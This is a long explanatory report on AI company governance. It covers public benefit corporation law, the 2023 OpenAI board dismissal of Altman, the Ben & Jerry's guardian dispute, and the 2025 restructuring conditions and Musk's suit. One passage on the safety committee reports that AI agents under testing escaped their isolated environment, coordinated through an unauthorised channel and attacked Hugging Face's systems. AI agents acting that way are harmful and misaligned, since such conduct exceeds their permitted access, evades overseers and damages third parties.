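Critics say public benefit corporation status does little to hold a company to its mission. Not for Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, described a public benefit corporation's duty to its mission as "toothless in practice". Lévesque compared Alphabet, a conventional corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. If that is right, the legal form has made little difference so far. The comparison doesn't rule out a greater effect in future, because all three companies compete for the same customers and need vast amounts of capital, and these pressures could easily outweigh the effect of a statute.

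Defenders reply that the form is valuable because it protects directors who already want to put the public first, and that it was never meant to compel anyone. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered factors other than the price.

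The MPower ruling makes this reply much stronger. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that directors of a public benefit corporation "can and must balance" the three interests even when they sell control of the company. Anthropic's board could therefore reject the highest cash bid if the bidder had a poor safety record.

Weiss argues that outside such sales, ordinary company law already gives directors most of this protection, since they can usually present safety as good for long-term value. A start-up can also ask investors to promise in advance not to sue over particular decisions, and Delaware's courts have upheld some such promises. Venture capitalists seldom sue founders anyway, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals.

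Parts of this argument are weaker once a company goes public. Its thousands of new shareholders have signed no such promise and have no reputation among founders to protect. The promises also do not cover a director's intentional breach of the duty of loyalty. In a conventional company, deliberately giving up shareholders' money for safety could be such a breach. Public benefit status lets directors do that openly, and it would have given Craigslist's owners a much better defence of their poison pill.

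Section 365 gives real but fairly narrow protection to directors who put the mission ahead of profit, and it protects directors who favor growth just as well. A founder who picks the board can choose directors who will record their concern for humanity and then vote for growth.

Someone who wanted to bind reluctant directors would need a veto over particular decisions, such as the release of a model that had failed a safety test. Weiss points out that any Delaware company can write such a veto into its charter or, under a recent amendment, grant it to a shareholder by contract. But in a conventional company, investors might challenge a veto that put safety ahead of their returns by arguing that the directors had breached their duties in agreeing to it. That challenge would be harder in a public benefit corporation, where directors are allowed to give up some profit for the mission.

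## What has happened when mission guardians used their power?

Mission guardians have twice openly used their power against investors' wishes, and they failed both times. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, tried to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territories, but the local seller gained a permanent right to keep selling there. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company, Anthropic, where people whom investors did not choose can override investors for a mission that conflicts sharply with profit (*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026).

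### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit's board fully controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and the board's members chose their own successors. Microsoft owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but had no say in choosing the directors. OpenAI had warned every investor that the mission came before profit and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

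Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The three outside directors could not outvote the insiders, so they needed Sutskever's vote.

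Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the outside directors' request, he compiled a 52-page memo, mostly from screenshots supplied by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors. He testified in October 2025 that he did so because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

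On Friday 17 November the directors told Altman by video call that he had lost his job and his board seat. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only minutes beforehand, publicly promised to work with Murati but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors.

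OpenAI's executives told the board the company would not survive without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the directors could not have a duty to let it die. Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine this being true in extreme circumstances, but that his answer at that point was "definitely" no.

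The remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. On Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever later told a jury that he had wanted to save the company from destruction.

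Even after Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held three of the four board seats, and no investor or employee had the legal power to remove them. They still gave way. On 22 November the company announced that Altman would return, and that two new directors would join D'Angelo while the rest of the board stepped down. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that Microsoft gained a non-voting board seat, which it later gave up. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

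Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because a sale of their shares was pending and OpenAI's collapse would have made those shares almost worthless, but this does not show that most of them signed for the money. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, testified that he had not worried about losing it that weekend.

### Safety, candour or trust?

The directors attributed Altman's removal to his lack of candour, and the sworn evidence supports that explanation better than any other. In May 2026 jurors in Musk's suit against OpenAI watched video testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati, and heard Sutskever in person. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She also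 said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

McCauley similarly said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman rejected these descriptions and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

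The agreement of four former colleagues is substantial evidence, but their accounts were not all independent. Sutskever's memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him, and he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. The testimony also came out in a suit by a competitor who wanted the court to remove Altman.

The evidence that a particular safety failure led to the dismissal is weaker. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert they had hired, testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that the allegation was true. Sutskever, who had raised the matter in his memo, said under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

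Personal conflict may also have played a part. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman clashed with her over it, and Sutskever at one point supported asking her to leave the board.

The outside review mentioned earlier attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety. That fits the testimony, but the two are related. Outside directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is about to release and what its tests have found. If they stop believing the chief executive, they cannot judge whether the company is being careful, even if they have no evidence that any product is dangerous. A loss of trust therefore probably caused the dismissal, and the board's responsibility for safety made that loss harder to tolerate.

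### Ben & Jerry's and its Israeli licensee

Ben & Jerry's guardians had much narrower powers. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000, it agreed to a board of eleven, nine of whom would choose their own successors. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

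For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory that supported the local economy.

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territories beyond its 1967 borders. In 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. Zinger kept selling in the settlements, apparently because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers based on their location. He could hardly have ended those sales without leaving the Israeli market altogether.

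On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted this promise included and publicly disowned it the same day.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period, while Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever published disappointing results at around the same time, so neither figure isolates the effect of the announcement. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but by then a takeover bid had also failed and an activist investor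 had arrived.

Sales continued because Unilever made Zinger, who had been a licensee, an owner who no longer needed permission. In June 2022, it settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring to him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The board sued Unilever, arguing that the transfer took away its control over the brand. The two sides settled that December, before a court had made a final ruling on whether Unilever was entitled to make the transfer.

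In the settlement, the guardians won Unilever's promise to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups with Unilever's consent. But Unilever rejected her first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. The board sued again that November.

In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. A new nine-year term limit in Ben & Jerry's bylaws disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left only the two company appointees on the board, even though the owner supposedly could not remove the independent directors. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

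It is debatable whether they were protecting the mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the original mission was about matters such as sustainability and farming, and that the company's articles required it to be nonpartisan. But the articles also commit the company to eliminating injustices in "international communities", which could easily cover the board's decision. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he and Reiter describe.

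### Informal control

OpenAI's directors had all the legal rights they needed, but they still lost. Weiss uses their defeat to illustrate informal control, the influence that people have over a company because it depends on them. Venture capitalists usually invest in stages, so they can threaten to withhold the next payment. Large technology companies can threaten to withhold computing power. A founder can threaten to leave, which may be just as damaging if employees and investors would follow.

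A founder's threat to leave is strongest when the founder is one of the "superstar" chief executives discussed earlier, whose power over boards the law professors Assaf Hamdani and Kobi Kastiel have studied. Altman had no block of votes, but most of OpenAI's staff were prepared to follow him. According to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, he said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure.

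Weiss uses a model to show why even a perfectly public-spirited guardian might give in. Releasing a product now would be worth *V* to society, counting benefits and risks. Adding a safety feature first would raise that value by 10 but reduce the company's profit. An investor threatens to shut the company down unless it releases the product immediately, and a shutdown would be worth 0.

| Value without the feature (*V*) | Guardian's choice without a threat | Guardian's choice under threat | Loss to society |
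|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | Do not release: 0 | Do not release: 0 | 0 |
| −5 | Add the feature and release: 5 | Let the company close: 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Add the feature and release: 15 | Release without the feature: 5 | 10 |

In the last case, the guardian releases a less safe product because the alternative is no product. Giving in is the best decision open to the guardian, so it does not prove that the guardian is weak or corrupt. To be immune to such threats, a guardian would have to put reducing risk above everything else, and would then deny society many useful products.

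OpenAI's directors were in a worse position than the guardian in the model, because holding firm would not have stopped the work. The staff would have continued it at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's board had no authority. If the directors thought this outcome was worth −20 to society, they would have done better to accept even a product worth −15. Toner's remark about destroying the company could make sense if the technology would disappear with it, but it was much harder to defend once Microsoft had offered the staff jobs.

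But informal control depends on circumstances. The employees' threat was credible because a company with enough money and computers was ready to hire them all at once. It would have been weaker if they had needed to find jobs separately, or if the board had convinced them that it had good reasons for removing Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

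Unilever prevailed over the guardians of Ben & Jerry's mainly through its formal powers, since it had appointed the chief executive and controlled the business that it transferred to Zinger. The case is a poor example of informal control, because the guardians faced no superstar and no staff threatened to walk out. It shows that a guardian with a veto over one kind of decision can lose to an owner who achieves the same result through another kind.

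### Can guardians do too much?

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little and let profit override the mission. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians can also do too much. Investors cannot dismiss them, and no one can tie their pay to results, because there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity. Guardians may therefore take drastic action that hurts investors and also defeats their own purpose. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and believe it happened at both companies.

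The claim that the guardians hurt investors is only partly right for OpenAI. The board put investors' money in serious danger, but the danger passed within a week. The company was worth $80 billion three months later and $852 billion by May 2026. Unilever's investors very probably lost money, though nobody knows how much of the fall in its share price the ice cream dispute caused.

There is better evidence that OpenAI's mission suffered. Rosie Campbell, who worked there on AI safety, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, and another that worked on keeping such systems under human control. Sutskever and Murati left and founded competing companies. But Altman would also have stayed in charge if the board had done nothing, and commercial pressure might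 have ended the safety teams anyway. The failed dismissal probably made matters worse by removing the directors most willing to oppose him, but it is impossible to tell by how much.

Ben & Jerry's is the clearest example of a mission backfiring, because the guardians left Zinger in a stronger position than before. But Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have cared more about taking a public stand than about succeeding. The directors also ended the arrangement under which Ben & Jerry's itself licensed the sales. Someone who mainly wanted the company to have no part in them might call that a partial success.

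Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under normal directors, chosen by people with money at risk. But the Nvidia case described earlier suggests that ordinary boards can also lose a star chief executive and then find that they cannot do without him. Shareholders elect Nvidia's board, which, as Orton reported, unanimously reinstated Jensen Huang in November 2026, eleven days after the company had announced his resignation.

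#### Two failures are a small sample

According to Fried and Reiter, only OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's have ever had guardians whom investors could not dismiss. Both companies had a crisis, but two cases don't show that such arrangements usually lead to one. Even if only a quarter did, the first two would both do so about one time in sixteen. Ben & Jerry's also went more than twenty years without an open conflict. Weiss uses OpenAI and Anthropic as examples but declines to generalise from them, because two companies are too few to separate the effects of a structure from everything else about the firms.

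A wider sample gives a more favourable picture. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point to businesses owned by nonprofit foundations, which are common in Denmark and often have boards that choose their own successors. Studies generally find they perform about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. Fewer studies have examined their social record, but those suggest it is at least as good.

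Fried and Reiter would exclude most of these businesses because their foundations usually benefit from profit. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey, for example, needs the company's dividends to support a school, and the foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk uses its income for research and humanitarian work. Their objection is sound, since neither guardian has much reason to stop a profitable product. But these businesses are evidence against the broader idea that people who answer to no one will generally run a company badly.

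#### A flawed structure or a badly handled dismissal?

OpenAI's board made mistakes that other guardians could avoid. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience, while Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city". A better-prepared board could have checked the allegations with the people involved, explained itself to staff and investors, and chosen an interim chief executive who would stand by the decision. Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive, and Sutskever had supplied most of the board's evidence, but both signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

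But some of these mistakes followed from the structure. The directors gathered evidence in secret because they feared what Altman would do if he found out, and they relied on second-hand accounts because three of the four did not work at the company. Weiss argues that guardians may have better motives than founders but will usually know less about the technology. If they also distrust the founder, they are more likely to block something harmless. More experienced directors might have won in 2023, but they would have had just as little information and faced the same offer from Microsoft.

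OpenAI's later restructuring left its nonprofit in control, so its guardians could in principle dismiss Altman again. Fried and Reiter think this is unlikely in the near future. The present directors know that engineers can leave, and rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would protect the public less than it might have before. The directors also decide how the foundation spends its money, which gives them a reason to want the business to grow. If this is right, the failure of 2023 has made OpenAI's guardians more likely to do too little. Neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies a mission guardian.

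## Who can enforce OpenAI's charitable mission?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the strongest legal power to enforce OpenAI's mission, because a nonprofit still controls the company and they supervise nonprofits. In 2025 they used that power to make OpenAI change its plans. Elon Musk tried to enforce the mission as a donor but lost in May 2026 because he sued too late. No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

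### Why the state supervises charities

A nonprofit's directors cannot simply vote to use its assets for purposes other than those in its founding certificate. A charity that runs a hospital may sell it to a company, for example, but it must get a fair price and spend the proceeds on its charitable purpose. Similarly, the nonprofit behind OpenAI could bring investors into its business, provided it received fair value and the arrangement served its mission.

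A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous to oversee it themselves, so the state does it for them. OpenAI incorporated in 2015 in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also has authority, because OpenAI has its headquarters in California and the state's law covers nonprofits from elsewhere that do business or hold assets there.

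Either official can act without owning shares in OpenAI or having suffered a loss. But their authority is over the nonprofit, while OpenAI's for-profit business develops and sells the models. What they can do about a dangerous release therefore depends on how much control the nonprofit has over that business.

### From a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit until 2019, when it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, and OpenAI capped investors' profits. Under a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The nonprofit also kept the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded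 AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided never to sell AGI.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review that October, after news of the plan. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. More than 30 people, including legal experts, Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter, "Not for Private Gain", asking both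 attorneys general to stop the restructuring.

OpenAI abandoned the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would keep control. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. Jennings's office attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, while OpenAI also mentioned civil society's concerns. The signatories could not have sued OpenAI, but their letter gave a detailed legal argument to Jennings and Bonta, who had the power to do so.

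Some critics thought the new promise might mean little. In June, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that directors chosen by a nonprofit could still put profit first, since the law on public benefit corporations allows it. The attorneys general might then be giving orders to a nonprofit that lacked the power to carry them out.

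The final arrangement, in October 2025, partly dealt with this problem. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares it with the earlier structure and the abandoned plan:

| Question | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
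| Does the nonprofit have a special right to govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Who gets profits above the caps? | The nonprofit | Investors | Investors, including the nonprofit as a shareholder |
| What is the nonprofit's stake? | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The campaigners called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Both judgements are reasonable. The nonprofit became one of the richest in the world, but it gave up its right to decide what happens to AGI, and a fair price for that right is hard to determine. In OpenAI's defence, it needed enormous amounts of capital, and investors would probably have offered less to a company that might never be allowed to sell its most valuable product.

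### The conditions of October 2025

California Attorney General Rob Bonta and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fuller version of these commitments, and Delaware's conditions are largely the same.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company, but a special class of shares gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written consent to change the mission, sell the business or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. Altman could not, for example, give himself supervoting shares like Mark Zuckerberg's unless the foundation agreed.

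Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The foundation would then choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director who seemed too devoted to the mission, but they could not install one who cared less about it.

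On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance interests. Suppose again that a model would earn an extra $1 billion and cost outsiders $4 billion. Directors of most public benefit corporations could count the $1 billion as a reason to release the model, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore it.

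Directors could still consider money in the decision. They could sincerely argue that a profitable release serves the mission, because revenue pays for safety research and about a quarter of any increase in the company's value belongs to a charity. The rule also leaves other decisions to the ordinary balancing duty. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, for example, where OpenAI's commercial interests might conflict with the public's.

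The attorneys general also required the company to adopt OpenAI's charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A chief executive who kept this promise could give up an immense amount of money. The promise would be more clearly binding if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, but it is not. In September 2026, the campaigners were still asking OpenAI to confirm that it stood by the promise.

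### Who can stop a release?

Altman or his designee decides first whether to release a model. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then require OpenAI to reduce the model's risks or halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The memorandum also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right would normally require OpenAI to wait for the committee's agreement before releasing a model, while a power to halt lets a release go ahead unless the committee acts. The difference matters if the committee lacks the time or information to decide. The contract that defines the approval right is not public.

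Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, gave the best evidence of how it works when he testified in Musk's suit in May 2026. He said that it had formally requested a delay twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not resisted. His testimony shows that the committee does more than approve whatever Altman decides, but he did not make public when or why it had acted. Because the company accepted the requests, his testimony also does not show what would happen if Altman refused one.

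An incident two months later raised doubts about how much the committee knows. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

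The power to halt releases would not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing. The committee's mandate also covers how OpenAI develops models, so the committee could have demanded stricter testing, but only if it had known about the earlier problems. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about them. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

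The committee consists of part-time directors. As of September, the foundation had no chief executive, and there was no public sign that it employed anyone to help supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization", even though the foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

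### Two boards with mostly the same people

When OpenAI restructured, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Those directors would have had to remove themselves from the company's board to replace it. Every member of the safety committee except Kolter, its chair, also had a duty to the business they were supervising.

The attorneys general had foreseen this difficulty and required the committee's chair, Kolter, to stay off the company's board, though he may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. They also gave OpenAI a year to have another foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano may observe the company's board but not vote.

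Christiano's appointment gives the foundation a second director who has no duty to the company's investors, and he is well able to question its engineers. But he and Kolter are a small minority. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards in July, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap between the boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

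Even a director who served only the foundation would have a financial reason to favour growth on its behalf, because its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. The foundation will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years of the restructuring. A tenfold rise from the starting value of $500 billion would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion, not counting any new shares. The money would go to charity, which makes this a better motive than personal gain, but it still gives the foundation a reason to move quickly even when that might be less safe for the public.

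### What the attorneys general can do now

If the foundation's directors neglected the mission, either attorney general could sue them for breaching their duties. Bonta can also take disputes over the California memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without his consent. He agreed not to object relying on information from OpenAI, so he could reopen the matter if that information turned out to be false or incomplete.

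He would have a strong case if, for example, the directors had known a model was dangerous and released it to please investors. His case would be much weaker if they had studied the evidence and misjudged the danger, because they could say they had honestly tried to serve the mission.

Roberto Tallarita, the law professor quoted earlier, doubted that attorneys general have the time and staff to police nonprofits. But the restructuring showed that they can act forcefully when the stakes are high enough. Jennings spent more than a year on her review and hired an investment bank to check that the foundation got a fair deal. California can charge the foundation for experts who examine later changes to the foundation's control of the company.

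But reviewing one announced transaction is much easier than following a company that releases new models every few months. California's office is entitled to meet the company's senior managers every quarter and members of the foundation's board twice a year. Unless the office already knows what to ask for, it depends largely on what OpenAI chooses to tell it in those meetings. The company must also publicly report its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

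Outsiders know even less about whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments. When Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of them in September 2026, it could confirm compliance with only five. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It listed three as potentially breached: the rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission, the promise of staff and resources for the foundation, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The group is not neutral, since it opposed the restructuring, but it credited OpenAI where it found evidence of compliance.

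The attorneys general have interests besides the mission. The first numbered commitment in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the memorandum says the company brings California thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. Nothing suggests that Bonta accepted weaker safety terms in exchange, but an elected official who wants a large employer to stay has a reason not to press it too hard.

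### Musk's suit

Donors usually have little power over a charity after giving it money. Fortune (2025) reported that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust. Such a trust would have obliged OpenAI to use the money as he intended, to support a nonprofit that developed AI for the good of humanity.

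Elon Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in August. In March 2025 the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. She said it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also saw evidence that Musk had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. But she offered him an early trial because of the public interest, and in January 2026 she ruled that a jury should hear the claim.

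Musk's complaint originally contained 26 claims. He dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, which left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Fortune (2026)). These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had gained something they could not fairly keep. He also accused Microsoft of helping them breach the trust.

Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, paid to a charitable trust rather than to him. He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board. These remedies went far beyond what the attorneys general had demanded. They would also have severely weakened a competitor of Musk's company, xAI, and Altman accused him of suing for that reason. Selfish motives would not make Musk's claims wrong, but as a competitor he had little reason to accept a compromise that left OpenAI strong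 and better supervised.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted it at once and dismissed both claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The claim against Microsoft failed as well.

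Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form. The result therefore neither supports Musk's accusation that Altman and Brockman stole a charity nor clears them of it. It also did not settle whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust.

Time limits on lawsuits are reasonable, because witnesses forget and a company needs to know whether its structure is secure, but they make it harder to enforce a mission that a company abandons gradually. OpenAI set up its for-profit business in 2019, took ever larger investments from Microsoft and proposed to end the nonprofit's control in 2024. A donor who sues after the first step may seem to be overreacting, but waiting until the pattern is obvious may mean missing the deadline.

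Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has. The judge pointed out that an appeal would be difficult because the jury decided a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Even if he won, he would probably get only another chance to argue that OpenAI had broken its promise.

In a separate part of his suit that is still pending, Musk alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law, partly by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding its rivals. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July he won an order that could lead to a hearing on these claims, though the judge has been sceptical of them. A victory might help xAI and other competitors, but it would not enforce OpenAI's mission.

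### Would a stock market listing change who has control?

The verdict removed one obstacle to a stock market listing, and OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for one. O'Brien quotes the company as saying "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. By September, reports suggested a listing in 2027 or sooner.

Listing OpenAI on a stock exchange would not by itself end the foundation's control. The foundation can choose the company's directors for as long as it keeps its special shares, and only its own board can give them up. But selling new shares to the public would reduce the foundation's 26% stake, making it somewhat easier for other shareholders to remove a director. If the stake fell to 20%, they would need about 83% of the shares the foundation doesn't own, instead of 90%.

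The bigger risk is that the foundation agrees to weaken its own position, perhaps because investors will pay more for shares in a company with no one guarding its mission. The foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its special shares. The memorandum does not let him veto these changes, so to stop one he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers, and the safety committee's contractual rights, would remain in force after a stock market listing.

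### Comparing the possible enforcers

| Possible enforcer | Power | Information | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Can sue the foundation's directors and enforce the 2025 conditions | Regular meetings and notice of major changes, but much of it comes from OpenAI | A legal duty to the public, alongside many other cases and local economic interests |
| OpenAI Foundation | Can replace the company's directors and halt releases | Good access, but no visible oversight staff | A duty to the mission, alongside shared directors and a large financial stake |
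| Donors | Can sue only if their gifts came with binding terms, and only in time | Little, until a court orders disclosure | Varies, and Musk also runs a competitor |
| Staff | Cannot normally sue over the mission, but can leave or speak out | The best of anyone | Mixed, since many own shares |
| The public | Cannot sue over the mission | Published reports, journalism and court records | A direct interest in safety, but little reason for any one person to spend much on it |

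OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they could force the board to reverse its decision, but they used that power to bring Altman back. They are more likely to help enforce the mission by supplying information. Former employees signed the 2025 open letter. If current staff told an attorney general that the company had skipped a safety check, the attorney general would know which documents to demand.

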